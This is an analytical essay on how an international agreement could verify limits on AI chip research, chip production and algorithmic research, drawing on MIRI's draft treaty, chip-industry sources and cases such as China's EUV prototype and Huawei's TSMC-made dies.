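# Verifying International Rules on AI Hardware Research and AI Software Research

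## What hardware and software research rules would forbid

Artificial intelligence improves when developers use more chips, better chips, or methods that get more out of the same chips. An international agreement to slow AI could therefore restrict hardware research, which makes AI chips better, or software research, which improves algorithms, training methods and training data to get more capability from the same chips. Governments that signed such an agreement would want verification, meaning methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Could they check a rule on chips more easily than a rule on algorithms?

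No such treaty is in force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that advocates a halt, has drafted one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal starts from the view that superhuman AI, if built with present methods, will most likely end in catastrophe. The draft exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book of that name, says its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is fuller and concedes that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Both versions are still useful for thinking about verification because they spell out what an inspector would have to look for.

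### Why freezing one input leaves the others growing

Researchers combine the inputs to AI progress in a quantity they call effective compute. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Epoch AI gives the usual definition: the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. Computing power is itself a product, so for a training run of fixed length the whole can be written out as

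effective compute = number of chips × performance of each chip × software efficiency.

If a new training method halves the computation needed for a given result, a developer with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 2,000.

All three factors have been growing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates about fivefold for the most compute-intensive models. The safety report also estimates that developers need two to six times less computation each year to reach the same performance. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly saving. Separating the hardware growth into more chips and better chips is harder. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation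 each year, which would mean that spending on chips accounts for the remaining, roughly threefold yearly increase.

The table compounds these rates over three years, using fourfold growth for hardware, of which 1.3-fold comes from better chips, and threefold growth for software. It assumes that a rule stops one factor completely while the others keep growing at the same rate.

| What the rule freezes | Growth in effective compute after three years |
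|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1,700-fold |
| Performance of each chip | about 790-fold |
| Software efficiency | 64-fold |
| Number of chips | about 59-fold |
| Number and performance of chips | 27-fold |

On these numbers, a perfect ban on better chips would by itself set developers back by about four months over three years. The figure is rough because performance per dollar differs from performance per chip, and the rates come from different studies of different trends. Multiplying the factors is also an approximation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that several of the most consequential algorithmic innovations bring different gains at small and large scale. Where a method helps only on a very large cluster, a freeze on chips would also hold back some software progress. Even with these caveats, a rule that restricts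 only one factor would not be enough.

MIRI's own draft, for example, would let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100 equivalents without monitoring. An H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft specifies. The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit. If software efficiency then tripled every year, after three years the same chips could match the prohibited run in about four weeks. At the low end of the range of growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would take them three months, and at the high end less than four days.

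Scher and colleagues argue that to keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to cut the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster by a factor of three each year, until the rule covered ordinary home computers. They also worry about sudden jumps such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By one estimate they cite, it cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body could plan for a steady threefold decline each year, but it would get little warning of another jump like this.

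### Research, production, possession and use

"A rule on hardware" can mean at least four things. Governments can restrict research, so that nobody works out how to make a better chip. They can restrict production by limiting the output of fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. They can also restrict possession, meaning who holds the chips and where, or use, meaning what the owners run on them.

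MIRI's draft has provisions for all four, in addition to its research rule. Fabs could keep making AI chips only under monitoring, and in the fuller version the treaty's governing council may also cap annual output. Owners would have to place every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents in a facility that their government has reported to inspectors. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, and in the fuller version would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

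A country whose fabs make 100,000 AI chips a year, all of one design, could double the computing power it adds each year under either a ban on designing better chips alone or a cap on chip production alone. Under the ban, it could build a second set of fabs and make 200,000 of the old chips a year. Under a cap of 100,000 chips a year, the second set of fabs would be illegal, but the country could design a chip with twice the performance and make 100,000 of those.

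To verify a cap on chip production, an inspector needs a reliable count of the chips leaving the factory, but to verify a ban on hardware research, she needs to know what engineers are working on, possibly years before any chip exists. Engineers design chips using specialised software, known as chip design tools or electronic design automation, and the design is only a set of files until a fab makes the chip.

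A cap that counted H100 equivalents instead of individual chips would close the gap in the example, since each of the better chips would count double. There would still be a reason to restrict the design work. Scher and colleagues note that more efficient chips use less electricity for the same performance, which would make a data centre full of them easier to hide.

The common claim that hardware is easier to control than software applies more to making and possessing chips than to researching them. MIRI calls software considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and proposes to control AI mainly through chips, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines that TSMC uses. That concentration would help inspectors track the production and possession of chips, but it would help them much less in detecting that a team of engineers had worked out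 a better chip design without producing it.

Software fits the fourfold scheme less well. Anyone can easily copy an algorithm, so a cap on production would be meaningless, and limits on possession would be very hard to enforce once a method is public. A rule on use is more promising. In the fuller version of the draft, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list, so a team that secretly found a better method could not legally use it on a monitored cluster.

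### The five kinds of research in MIRI's Article VIII

The research rule itself is in *Article VIII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, which designates five kinds of work as restricted research. Three concern software:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, if they raise capability or make the development, deployment or use of AI more efficient;
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, or on consumer hardware;
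- approaches to AI other than machine learning.

The remaining two concern hardware:

- advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components;
- the design of AI chips with higher performance or better efficiency.

Some of these are on the list because they would make AI more capable, and others because they would make its development harder to monitor. Scattered training is the clearest example of the second kind. Monitoring large data centres works only if training requires them, and a method that spread a training run over thousands of small ones would defeat such monitoring without making the resulting model any better. New fabrication methods raise a similar worry, since chip production can be monitored largely because it is so complex and concentrated. Approaches beyond machine learning are listed because they might need few chips, or no specialised ones.

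The first software category is very broad. *If Anyone Builds It* defines the methods for creating frontier models to include network architectures, training algorithms, curating and generating training data, and ways of splitting work among chips. It excludes techniques that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompting. Yet Scher and colleagues, in their commentary on the fuller version, say the ban would have to cover algorithms for running models as well as training them. Research into better ways to run an existing model might or might not be forbidden, depending on which passage one reads.

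The fuller version is also narrower in its wording. It folds the other approaches to AI into the opening clause, which leaves four listed kinds. It restricts training research only where the work would "significantly" increase capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation required, and it exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. This would spare a good deal of harmless research, but it would make inspection harder because inspectors would have to judge the size of an improvement. They could not tell from the code alone whether a method that saves 20 percent of the computation counts as a dramatic one. The two hardware categories have no such qualifiers.

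A division of the inspecting body would sort all restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Controlled research could continue, but the government concerned would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Banned research would have to stop, and governments could not support it elsewhere by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying tools and chips. Neither version of the draft says which of the listed kinds of research belong in each class. The division would decide that and could change its decision later. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the inspecting body could immediately change the limits of restricted research, subject to the council's approval after thirty days.

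It is therefore still unclear how much hardware research such a treaty would stop. Scher, also the first-named author of the fuller draft, takes no position in his 2026 paper on what should be prohibited and lists chip design only as a potential candidate. The choice matters a great deal for verification, because any sign of the work is evidence of a breach under a ban, whereas if research is only controlled, inspectors have to find the forbidden project among the permitted ones.

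### Inspectors, declared organisations and covert projects

*If Anyone Builds It* assigns inspections to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The fuller version assigns them to a technical body under a council that initially consists of the United States and China, and both countries also run their own verification efforts. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* adds a domestic agency in each country, which would keep in touch with researchers working near the restricted fields and penalize those who violated the restrictions.

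Inspectors would know more about some of the people under inspection than others. Scher expects organisations that could plausibly do restricted research to declare themselves and accept monitoring. He gives the examples of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could keep serving their existing models but not develop more capable ones. Inspectors know where these organisations are and can ask for their records. In a covert project, a government hides the project's existence, perhaps using a secret data centre and a competent security service, so inspectors must first discover that it exists. Scher also considers academics and small groups who might continue restricted research out of conviction. He expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach.

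Inspectors can miss a violation or accuse a party that has kept the rules. With any given method of inspection, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose five of 500 declared laboratories are cheating, and a review flags 90% of the cheaters and 2% of the honest laboratories. It will flag about 14 laboratories, of which about 10 are honest. If the inspectors demand stronger evidence before flagging a laboratory, they will wrongly flag fewer honest ones but miss more of the five cheaters.

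The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The drafters compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and someone who believes that will tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing one project. But false alarms would also be harmful under this treaty, because the draft presumes that AI development outside its limits aims at superintelligence and permits responses ranging from trade restrictions to cyber and military action. A government that thinks the danger is smaller, or fears that a rival will use accusations against it, would want a much higher standard of proof.

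Rules on hardware research and on software research can both ban legitimate work or allow work they were meant to stop, because the two often look alike. A fab that refines its process for smartphone chips may learn how to make better AI chips on the same equipment. A team that cuts the cost of training a permitted medical model may have found a method that works just as well on a general one.

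## Checking research on chip design and manufacturing methods

Because a chip design is only a set of files until a fab makes the chip, inspectors looking for forbidden design work would mostly have to track software and records. Research on new manufacturing methods needs wafers, chemicals and machines almost from the beginning, so inspectors could also look for equipment.

### From an idea to a working sample

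A design project starts with an architecture study, in which engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip should have, how much memory it needs and how data will travel between them. They test the options in a rough software model. Then they describe the circuit in code, simulate its behaviour and use chip design tools to turn the code into a layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. The layout must follow the fab's process design kit, a set of files that lists the components the fab can make and the rules for arranging them.

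The designers send the finished layout to the fab, a step known as tape-out. The fab or a specialist supplier makes the masks, which are patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer of the chip. The fab then processes some test wafers. The designers measure the first samples, look for faults and usually order corrected masks.

| Stage | Trace it leaves | Who sees it | What an inspector could check |
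|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture study | Notes, rough software models | The design team | Staff interviews, project files |
| Simulation and detailed design | Circuit code, tool licences, heavy use of servers | The design team and, in part, the tool vendor | Licence records, computer logs, the code itself |
| Layout | Layout files, a copy of the process design kit | The design team and the fab | Who holds the kit, and for which product |
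| Masks | An order and a set of physical plates | The mask maker and the fab | Whether the masks match an approved design |
| Test wafers | Wafers and machine logs | Fab staff | Whether every batch belongs to a declared project |
| Measurement and revision | Working samples, test results, new masks | The designers, the fab, packaging and test firms | Speed, power use and size of the samples |

A custom AI chip normally takes several years to develop, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Jalapeño is a chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) claims that the two companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for such an advanced chip. But McKay reported in *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* that they had already been working together on chip designs for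 18 months by October 2025, so some of the thinking behind Jalapeño may predate the nine months. An inspector could easily miss this early phase because it leaves almost no evidence outside the design team's files.

The number of people involved in designing a chip varies widely. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated that designing a new GPU, the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI, takes 3,000 person-years. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, that is $900 million in labour. A company that gets the standard parts from a partner needs far fewer staff of its own. 3DTested's *OpenAI and Broadcom to finalize custom AI processor in the coming months* puts OpenAI's chip team at 40 engineers. This trade report is unconfirmed and its figure excludes Broadcom's staff, but it suggests that only a few dozen people may know what is new about a chip.

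Errors make a secret chip project easier to detect. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most needed several rounds of revision. ("Functional verification" means checking that a chip design works, not verifying a treaty.) In the study's executive findings, Siemens EDA adds that this checking takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late. The survey had 320 respondents working on custom chips, so 5% is only about 16 people. Still, a secret project would probably have to use a fab more than once, and each use is another opportunity to detect it.

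### Monitoring design tools and fabs

One of Scher's two proposals for verifying a restriction on chip research is to monitor design tools. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which sell most of the advanced tools, would work with inspectors to keep their products away from prohibited projects, and fabs such as TSMC and Intel would control their process design kits in the same way. Even Nvidia designs its next GPUs with software from Cadence and Synopsys, the two biggest suppliers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026).

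This would help catch a company with no declared chip business that orders licences for hundreds of engineers, or a declared company that requests the kit for a process it has no permission to use. It would show much less about what a licensed customer is designing. Engineers often run the tools on their own company's computers, so a vendor may know how many licences are in use without seeing the circuit. To tell a forbidden AI chip from a permitted phone chip, inspectors would need the design files or a summary of them produced by software that both sides trust.

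Some work could be done without the vendors' knowledge. An architecture study needs only ordinary programming languages, and a covert team could use pirated copies or open-source tools for the later stages. China also has its own vendors, such as Empyrean, which Scher does not list. A Chinese team that combined domestic tools with a design kit from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would not have to deal with Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens, TSMC or Intel. Domestic tools may be weaker for the most advanced designs, but a government could accept a slower project in return for secrecy. To close this gap, China would have to put its own vendors and SMIC under inspection too.

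Scher's other mechanism is to monitor the fabs. He notes that only a few companies, including TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, make the most advanced chips, and that they see much of their customers' designs. Inspectors could compare each layout with a list of approved ones and test the finished chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspection can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet.

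Fab monitoring would catch a chip designed with Empyrean's software as readily as one designed with Cadence's, provided the fab was under inspection. But a team could hide a small experimental circuit in a permitted test chip, so inspectors would have to check whole layouts, not only the product name on the order. They would also miss any design that was never manufactured. The first chips made from a new design often have errors, so an untested design is less valuable because its owner could not be confident that it worked. Even so, the designers would already have done most of the forbidden research.

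### How AI changes the size of a design team

Both mechanisms are easier to apply when a project needs hundreds of specialists, but AI has already removed some of that labour. When Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits from which engineers assemble a chip. Tom's Hardware reports that this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and that an AI system now does it overnight on a single GPU. In Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, Dally says the results are better than human designs. The 80 person-months saved amount to under seven person-years, only about 0.2% of Dally's 3,000 person-years for the whole project.

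AI systems can also complete an entire design if it is simple enough. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word specification into a processor layout ready for tape-out in 12 hours. By the paper's own comparison, the processor performs roughly like a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres, about 1/166,000 of the area of an H100. The agent had trouble with architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that a newer version built an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. Both results come from the agent's developers and concern layouts, so they don't show how many faults a fab's first samples would have had.

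OpenAI says that its models sped up parts of its nine-month project, but it doesn't estimate how much time they saved. Across the industry, most teams still use AI for individual tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 respondents had moved beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated into how they check designs. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is far from designing chips without human input.

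This evidence does not suggest that a few people can now design a leading AI chip in secret. But a treaty might have to last for decades, and the trend is making inspectors' work harder. If AI cut the work on a new GPU to a tenth, 100 engineers could finish it in three years. Such a team would buy fewer licences, recruit fewer known experts and include fewer people who might report the project. It would still need a process design kit and a fab, which is a reason to put more effort into checking the chips themselves.

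### A performance ceiling, and how to get around it

A treaty could prohibit chips that exceed a measurable level of performance. The H100 can serve as a reference here, although a real treaty would probably start from the best chip on sale when it took effect. By Nvidia's specifications, the fastest version of the H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, draws up to 700 watts and has 814 square millimetres of silicon. That is about 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt and 1.2 trillion per square millimetre.

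Suppose the treaty allows 10% more than this, or about 1.55 trillion per watt and 1.34 trillion per square millimetre. The per-watt limit would be too low, because Nvidia also sells the H100 as a 350-watt card that performs 756 trillion operations a second. That is about 2.2 trillion per watt, nearly 40% above the limit. The card uses the same basic design, but chips are more efficient at lower speed and voltage. Inspectors would therefore have to test a chip at many power settings and compare it with the best figure for the reference chip. A sensible limit would be about 2.4 trillion per watt, 10% above the card's figure.

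An inspector could then pick chips at random from a fab's output, run large matrix multiplications on them and measure their speed and power use. She could also open the chips to measure the area of the silicon. If a chip performed 1,300 trillion operations a second at 500 watts on 800 square millimetres, it would reach 2.6 trillion per watt and 1.6 trillion per square millimetre, breaking both limits. The manufacturer might use software to slow down the samples and unlock their full speed later. To guard against this, the inspector could count the arithmetic units under a microscope and estimate how fast they could run.

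The test works for chips that do more arithmetic with the same power or silicon, but there are many other ways to make a better AI chip.

**Memory.** To generate text for one user, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. If they take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes a second, can read them all at most 48 times a second. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed and power limit but reads 4.8 terabytes a second, which raises the maximum to 69 times. This makes it over 40% faster at this task, but limits on arithmetic speed and power would treat the two chips the same. StorageReview describes a larger change in Nvidia's Groq 3 chip, which uses stacked SRAM, a very fast type of memory, instead of the stacks of conventional high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

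**Packaging and networking.** A manufacturer can join two permitted pieces of silicon in one package, doubling the package's performance without changing either ratio. Better connections between chips also reduce the time chips spend waiting for data. If chips do useful work 45% of the time instead of 30%, a cluster gets 50% more work from them. OpenAI attributes its new chip's efficiency partly to moving less data and getting closer to its theoretical peak performance. A limit on peak performance would not capture either improvement.

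**Numerical precision.** A chip can perform more operations per second if each uses shorter numbers. To account for this, American export controls score chips by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or four times as many 4-bit ones, therefore gets the same score for both. But if developers learn to train models with 4-bit numbers, they could perform up to four times as many training operations per second without the chip's score changing. A separate limit for each number format would catch this, as long as the treaty body added limits for new formats.

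These gaps matter a great deal. Dally credits shorter number formats with a 32-fold gain in GPU performance over about twelve years, and better manufacturing processes with only a threefold gain. Inspectors could add limits on memory speed and on connections between chips, and could measure how much electricity a chip uses to run a set of standard AI models. These steps would make evasion harder, though a manufacturer could tune a chip to do badly on the standard models and well on the manufacturer's own. A ceiling is mainly a way to catch large, general improvements in finished chips.

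### Research on manufacturing processes and machines

A fab develops a new manufacturing process by trial and error on real wafers. Engineers change the temperature of one step or the chemistry of another, measure the result and try again, often for years. This work leaves behind test wafers, machine settings and orders for unusual materials, and the suppliers who install and service the machines see some of it. An inspector could look for wafers that don't belong to any declared product, or measure whether transistors in finished chips are getting smaller or denser. She would find it harder to tell why a fab ran an experiment, since fabs also run test wafers to reduce defects in their existing chips.

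Chipmakers can also make chips denser without shrinking the transistors. The Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) describes a Huawei technique called Logic Folding, which the company says increases transistor density and shortens the paths that signals travel. Huawei hopes by 2031 to reach a density comparable to that of a 1.4-nanometre process, a generation beyond today's best, without relying on ever smaller transistors. A rule based only on how finely a fab can print would not cover much of this work.

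Research on lithography machines should be the easiest hardware research to find. EUV lithography, which prints the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, requires powerful lasers, droplets of molten tin and very precise mirrors. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, then spent billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019. One of its machines costs around $250 million, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons. Zeiss, the German company that supplies the mirrors, takes months to make them.

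### The EUV machine in Shenzhen

The same Reuters report described a prototype EUV machine that China had built in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025, according to two people with knowledge of the project. It filled nearly an entire factory floor because the builders, after failing to match the size of ASML's machines, made theirs many times larger to get more power. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

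China was open about wanting its own chip industry, but the project kept the machine and the people who built it secret. One engineer from ASML received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases. Huawei, which coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, kept its teams isolated from one another. Staff often slept on site during the week, and those on sensitive tasks had limited access to phones. The project took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. An inspector who relied on a list of known experts or on purchase records could have missed the project.

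The length of the secrecy depends on whether it is counted from the start of the project or from the completion of the prototype. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, and Reuters describes the prototype as the culmination of a six-year government initiative. The finished machine stayed out of the news for most of a year. In April 2025, when it already existed, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, though foreign intelligence services may have known more than he did.

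The story came out because insiders talked to journalists. There were also public clues. A Chinese team under ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. These clues pointed to a serious research effort but didn't show where the machine was or that it worked. This fits Scher's view that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to detect covert projects.

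The account rests mainly on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities answered Reuters' questions. In October 2026, however, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment, according to both WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) and the Russian-language report. His statement supports the central claim but not the details about false names or the date of the prototype. Later that month, The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* repeated that the Shenzhen machine had not yet made a working chip.

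Other Chinese projects are surprisingly open. The start-up Langdao Silex has announced a light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune. Another company, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million for its own light source, according to the Russian-language report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suggest that such announcements help to attract funding, justify state investment and persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. A treaty that banned the research would largely remove these reasons for publicity.

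The same experts doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them says China announced an older type of lithography machine years ago, but he has not yet heard of it being used in mass production. Prototypes do sometimes lead to production, however. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun limited production of machines that print with deep ultraviolet light, the generation before EUV.

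The Shenzhen project is evidence that large equipment does not necessarily make hardware research easy to detect. However, no inspectors had a right to enter the laboratory. One visit would have been enough to recognise a machine the size of a factory floor, although inspectors would have needed to know which building to ask for. This is also a single case, known only because people talked, so it does not indicate how many similar projects have stayed secret.

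An inspector who found smaller parts of such a machine would have a harder time judging what they were for. EUVIC says its prototype can already help find defects in chips and develop the light-sensitive coatings that fabs put on wafers. A treaty might well permit both uses, but they would involve the same light source that a lithography machine needs.

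## What exposes chip production and what can hide it

The builders of the Shenzhen prototype had to conceal one machine. A government that wanted new chips for a large secret AI project would have to conceal a working factory and its suppliers, or divert chips from a factory that inspectors already watch.

### Few factories and few suppliers

A handful of companies control the most important steps in chip production. According to the notes accompanying the If Anyone Builds It draft, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. ASML's EUV machines and Zeiss's mirrors are also bottlenecks. These figures date from 2025. TSMC also makes Nvidia's newest chips, but on a 3-nanometre process,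 which changes the list of plants.

An advanced fab is conspicuous. It covers a large site, runs day and night, uses electricity and purified water at a steady rate, and employs specialised technicians. Its suppliers have to keep sending parts and engineers to maintain the machines. Satellite pictures and utility records could therefore help inspectors find a large fab that a government had not declared, but they would reveal much less about what it was making.

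A state could try to build a second supply chain in secret. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that replicating the existing chain would take over a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. China's slow progress with EUV fits that estimate, but China has a domestic chip industry that works without EUV. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder predicts that China will be more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

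Other assessments of China's chipmaking are lower. The US House Select Committee on China finds that the country still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. These views are compatible, because a country can make most of its own semiconductors but few of the best ones. Even 1% of Nvidia's output would be far more than a small research cluster needs, so inspectors could not ignore the Chinese fabs.

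### From the declared fab to the registered data centre

Article VI of MIRI's draft would have inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication until its owner installs it in a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods and the exact definition of an AI chip factory to an annex they have not written. Existing inspection systems and the draft's other provisions suggest how the monitoring could work.

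Governments would first declare their fabs. The draft counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced, so it covers many plants besides the few that make most AI chips. Inspectors would have to decide which of these plants could make AI chips and therefore needed monitoring.

Next, inspectors would list the machines in each fab and compare the serial numbers with the suppliers' sales and service records. A fab can't process more wafers than its slowest group of machines allows, so inspectors could use this inventory to calculate an upper limit on its output. The draft controls machines more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the consent of every member of the Executive Council. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a country that left the treaty could use the machines to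 make new ones for much longer.

Inspectors could then count wafers. Fabs mark each wafer with a code, and their software logs the wafer as it moves between machines. The number of blank wafers that enter the plant should equal the number of finished wafers that leave, plus those that staff have scrapped or are still processing. Finished wafers go to a test station, where a machine checks each die, the small rectangle of silicon that will become a chip, and records whether it works. The number of working dies should match the number that arrive at the packaging plant.

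The packaging plant provides an independent check because it also receives memory. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a plant that reports 100,000 finished H100s should have used about 500,000 stacks. If the memory makers' records show that they delivered 600,000 stacks, and the plant can't present the other 100,000 or show that they were faulty, someone may be assembling chips elsewhere.

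Records are only useful if nobody can take wafers out of the fab unseen. The 1987 INF treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Watching the gates would work less well at a fab because a person could carry out a box of wafers that would yield hundreds of AI chips. Inspectors would need cameras and seals inside, and probably a permanent office.

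Nuclear monitoring offers precedents for putting cameras and inspectors in chip factories. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear facilities. The United States stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Chipmakers would worry more than power companies about losing trade secrets, since a camera that shows a batch of wafers moving between machines may also show how the process works. Inspectors could reduce this risk by concentrating on the entrances, the test station and the scrap bins, but they would learn less.

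The last step is to track the chips to their owners. Under Article V of the draft, governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. Each government would also keep a register of its larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report good chips as scrap and take them to a secret site.

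Scher and Thiergart recommend this approach over searching for secret data centres because the sites of a scattered training run could each be hard to find, while nearly all the chips come through the same few factories. They also consider chips that report their own location. According to MIRI's summary of their work, the chip would exchange signals with several servers, and the delays would show roughly where it was. But a well-equipped state might extract the chip's secret key and use it to fake the location.

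Some of this paperwork already exists. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes American rules from January 2026 that require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and to show that those customers check the identities of their own customers. Chipmakers must also send chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that they are no faster than reported. The post compares a fuller system to the regulation of addictive medicines, whose factories register with the government and accept inspections, and argues that chips would be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. The argument is fair about the burden on industry but weaker about verification, because medicine regulators don't usually have to worry that their own government is secretly diverting the product.

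### Phone chips, older machines and stockpiles

Fabs use some of the same equipment for AI chips and phone chips, which makes it somewhat easier for a cheating government to hide AI chip production. MIRI's notes argue that inspectors could easily distinguish the finished products, because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The two kinds of chip would often look different on the wafer too, since a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63 H100-sized dies but over 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each.

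Chip designers could remove these differences if inspectors relied on them. They could split an AI processor into several small dies, or do without high-bandwidth memory, as Nvidia did in the Groq 3. So inspectors would have to examine the circuits on a sample drawn from all wafers, including those the fab had labelled as phone chips.

Ordinary phones are much less of a worry. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips in different places.

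Older machines can also produce better chips than outsiders expect. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. The Canadian firm TechInsights opened one and concluded that SMIC had made its processor on a 7-nanometre process. Export controls had kept EUV machines from SMIC, so it used older deep ultraviolet machines and printed the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and gives more opportunities for faults.

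The teardown was good evidence that SMIC's process worked, but one phone was not enough to tell how many chips SMIC was making. That September, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence of production at scale. Under a treaty, inspectors could have counted the wafers inside SMIC, but only if the rules covered its fabs. A rule limited to fabs with EUV machines would have excluded SMIC. The 28-nanometre threshold in MIRI's draft would include it, but would also require many more inspections.

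A government could also build up a stockpile before the rules took effect. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days after it takes effect to find and register their clusters, and they would also have had the whole negotiation to prepare. They could hide finished chips, or hide dies and memory and assemble them later. Inspectors would have to estimate how many chips should exist from several years of sales records. A hidden stock normally loses value as better chips come out, but if the treaty also stopped hardware research, the hidden chips would remain as good as the legal ones.

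### The Huawei dies from TSMC

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American rules. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had meanwhile noticed that a chip it was making for another Chinese company, Sophgo, matched the one in Huawei's processor. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo and informed the American government. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

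By public estimates, more than two million dies reached Huawei. Even at 100 good dies per wafer, which is generous for a large AI processor, that would be at least 20,000 wafers. TSMC filled the orders even though it made the wafers in its own fabs and had the layout on file.

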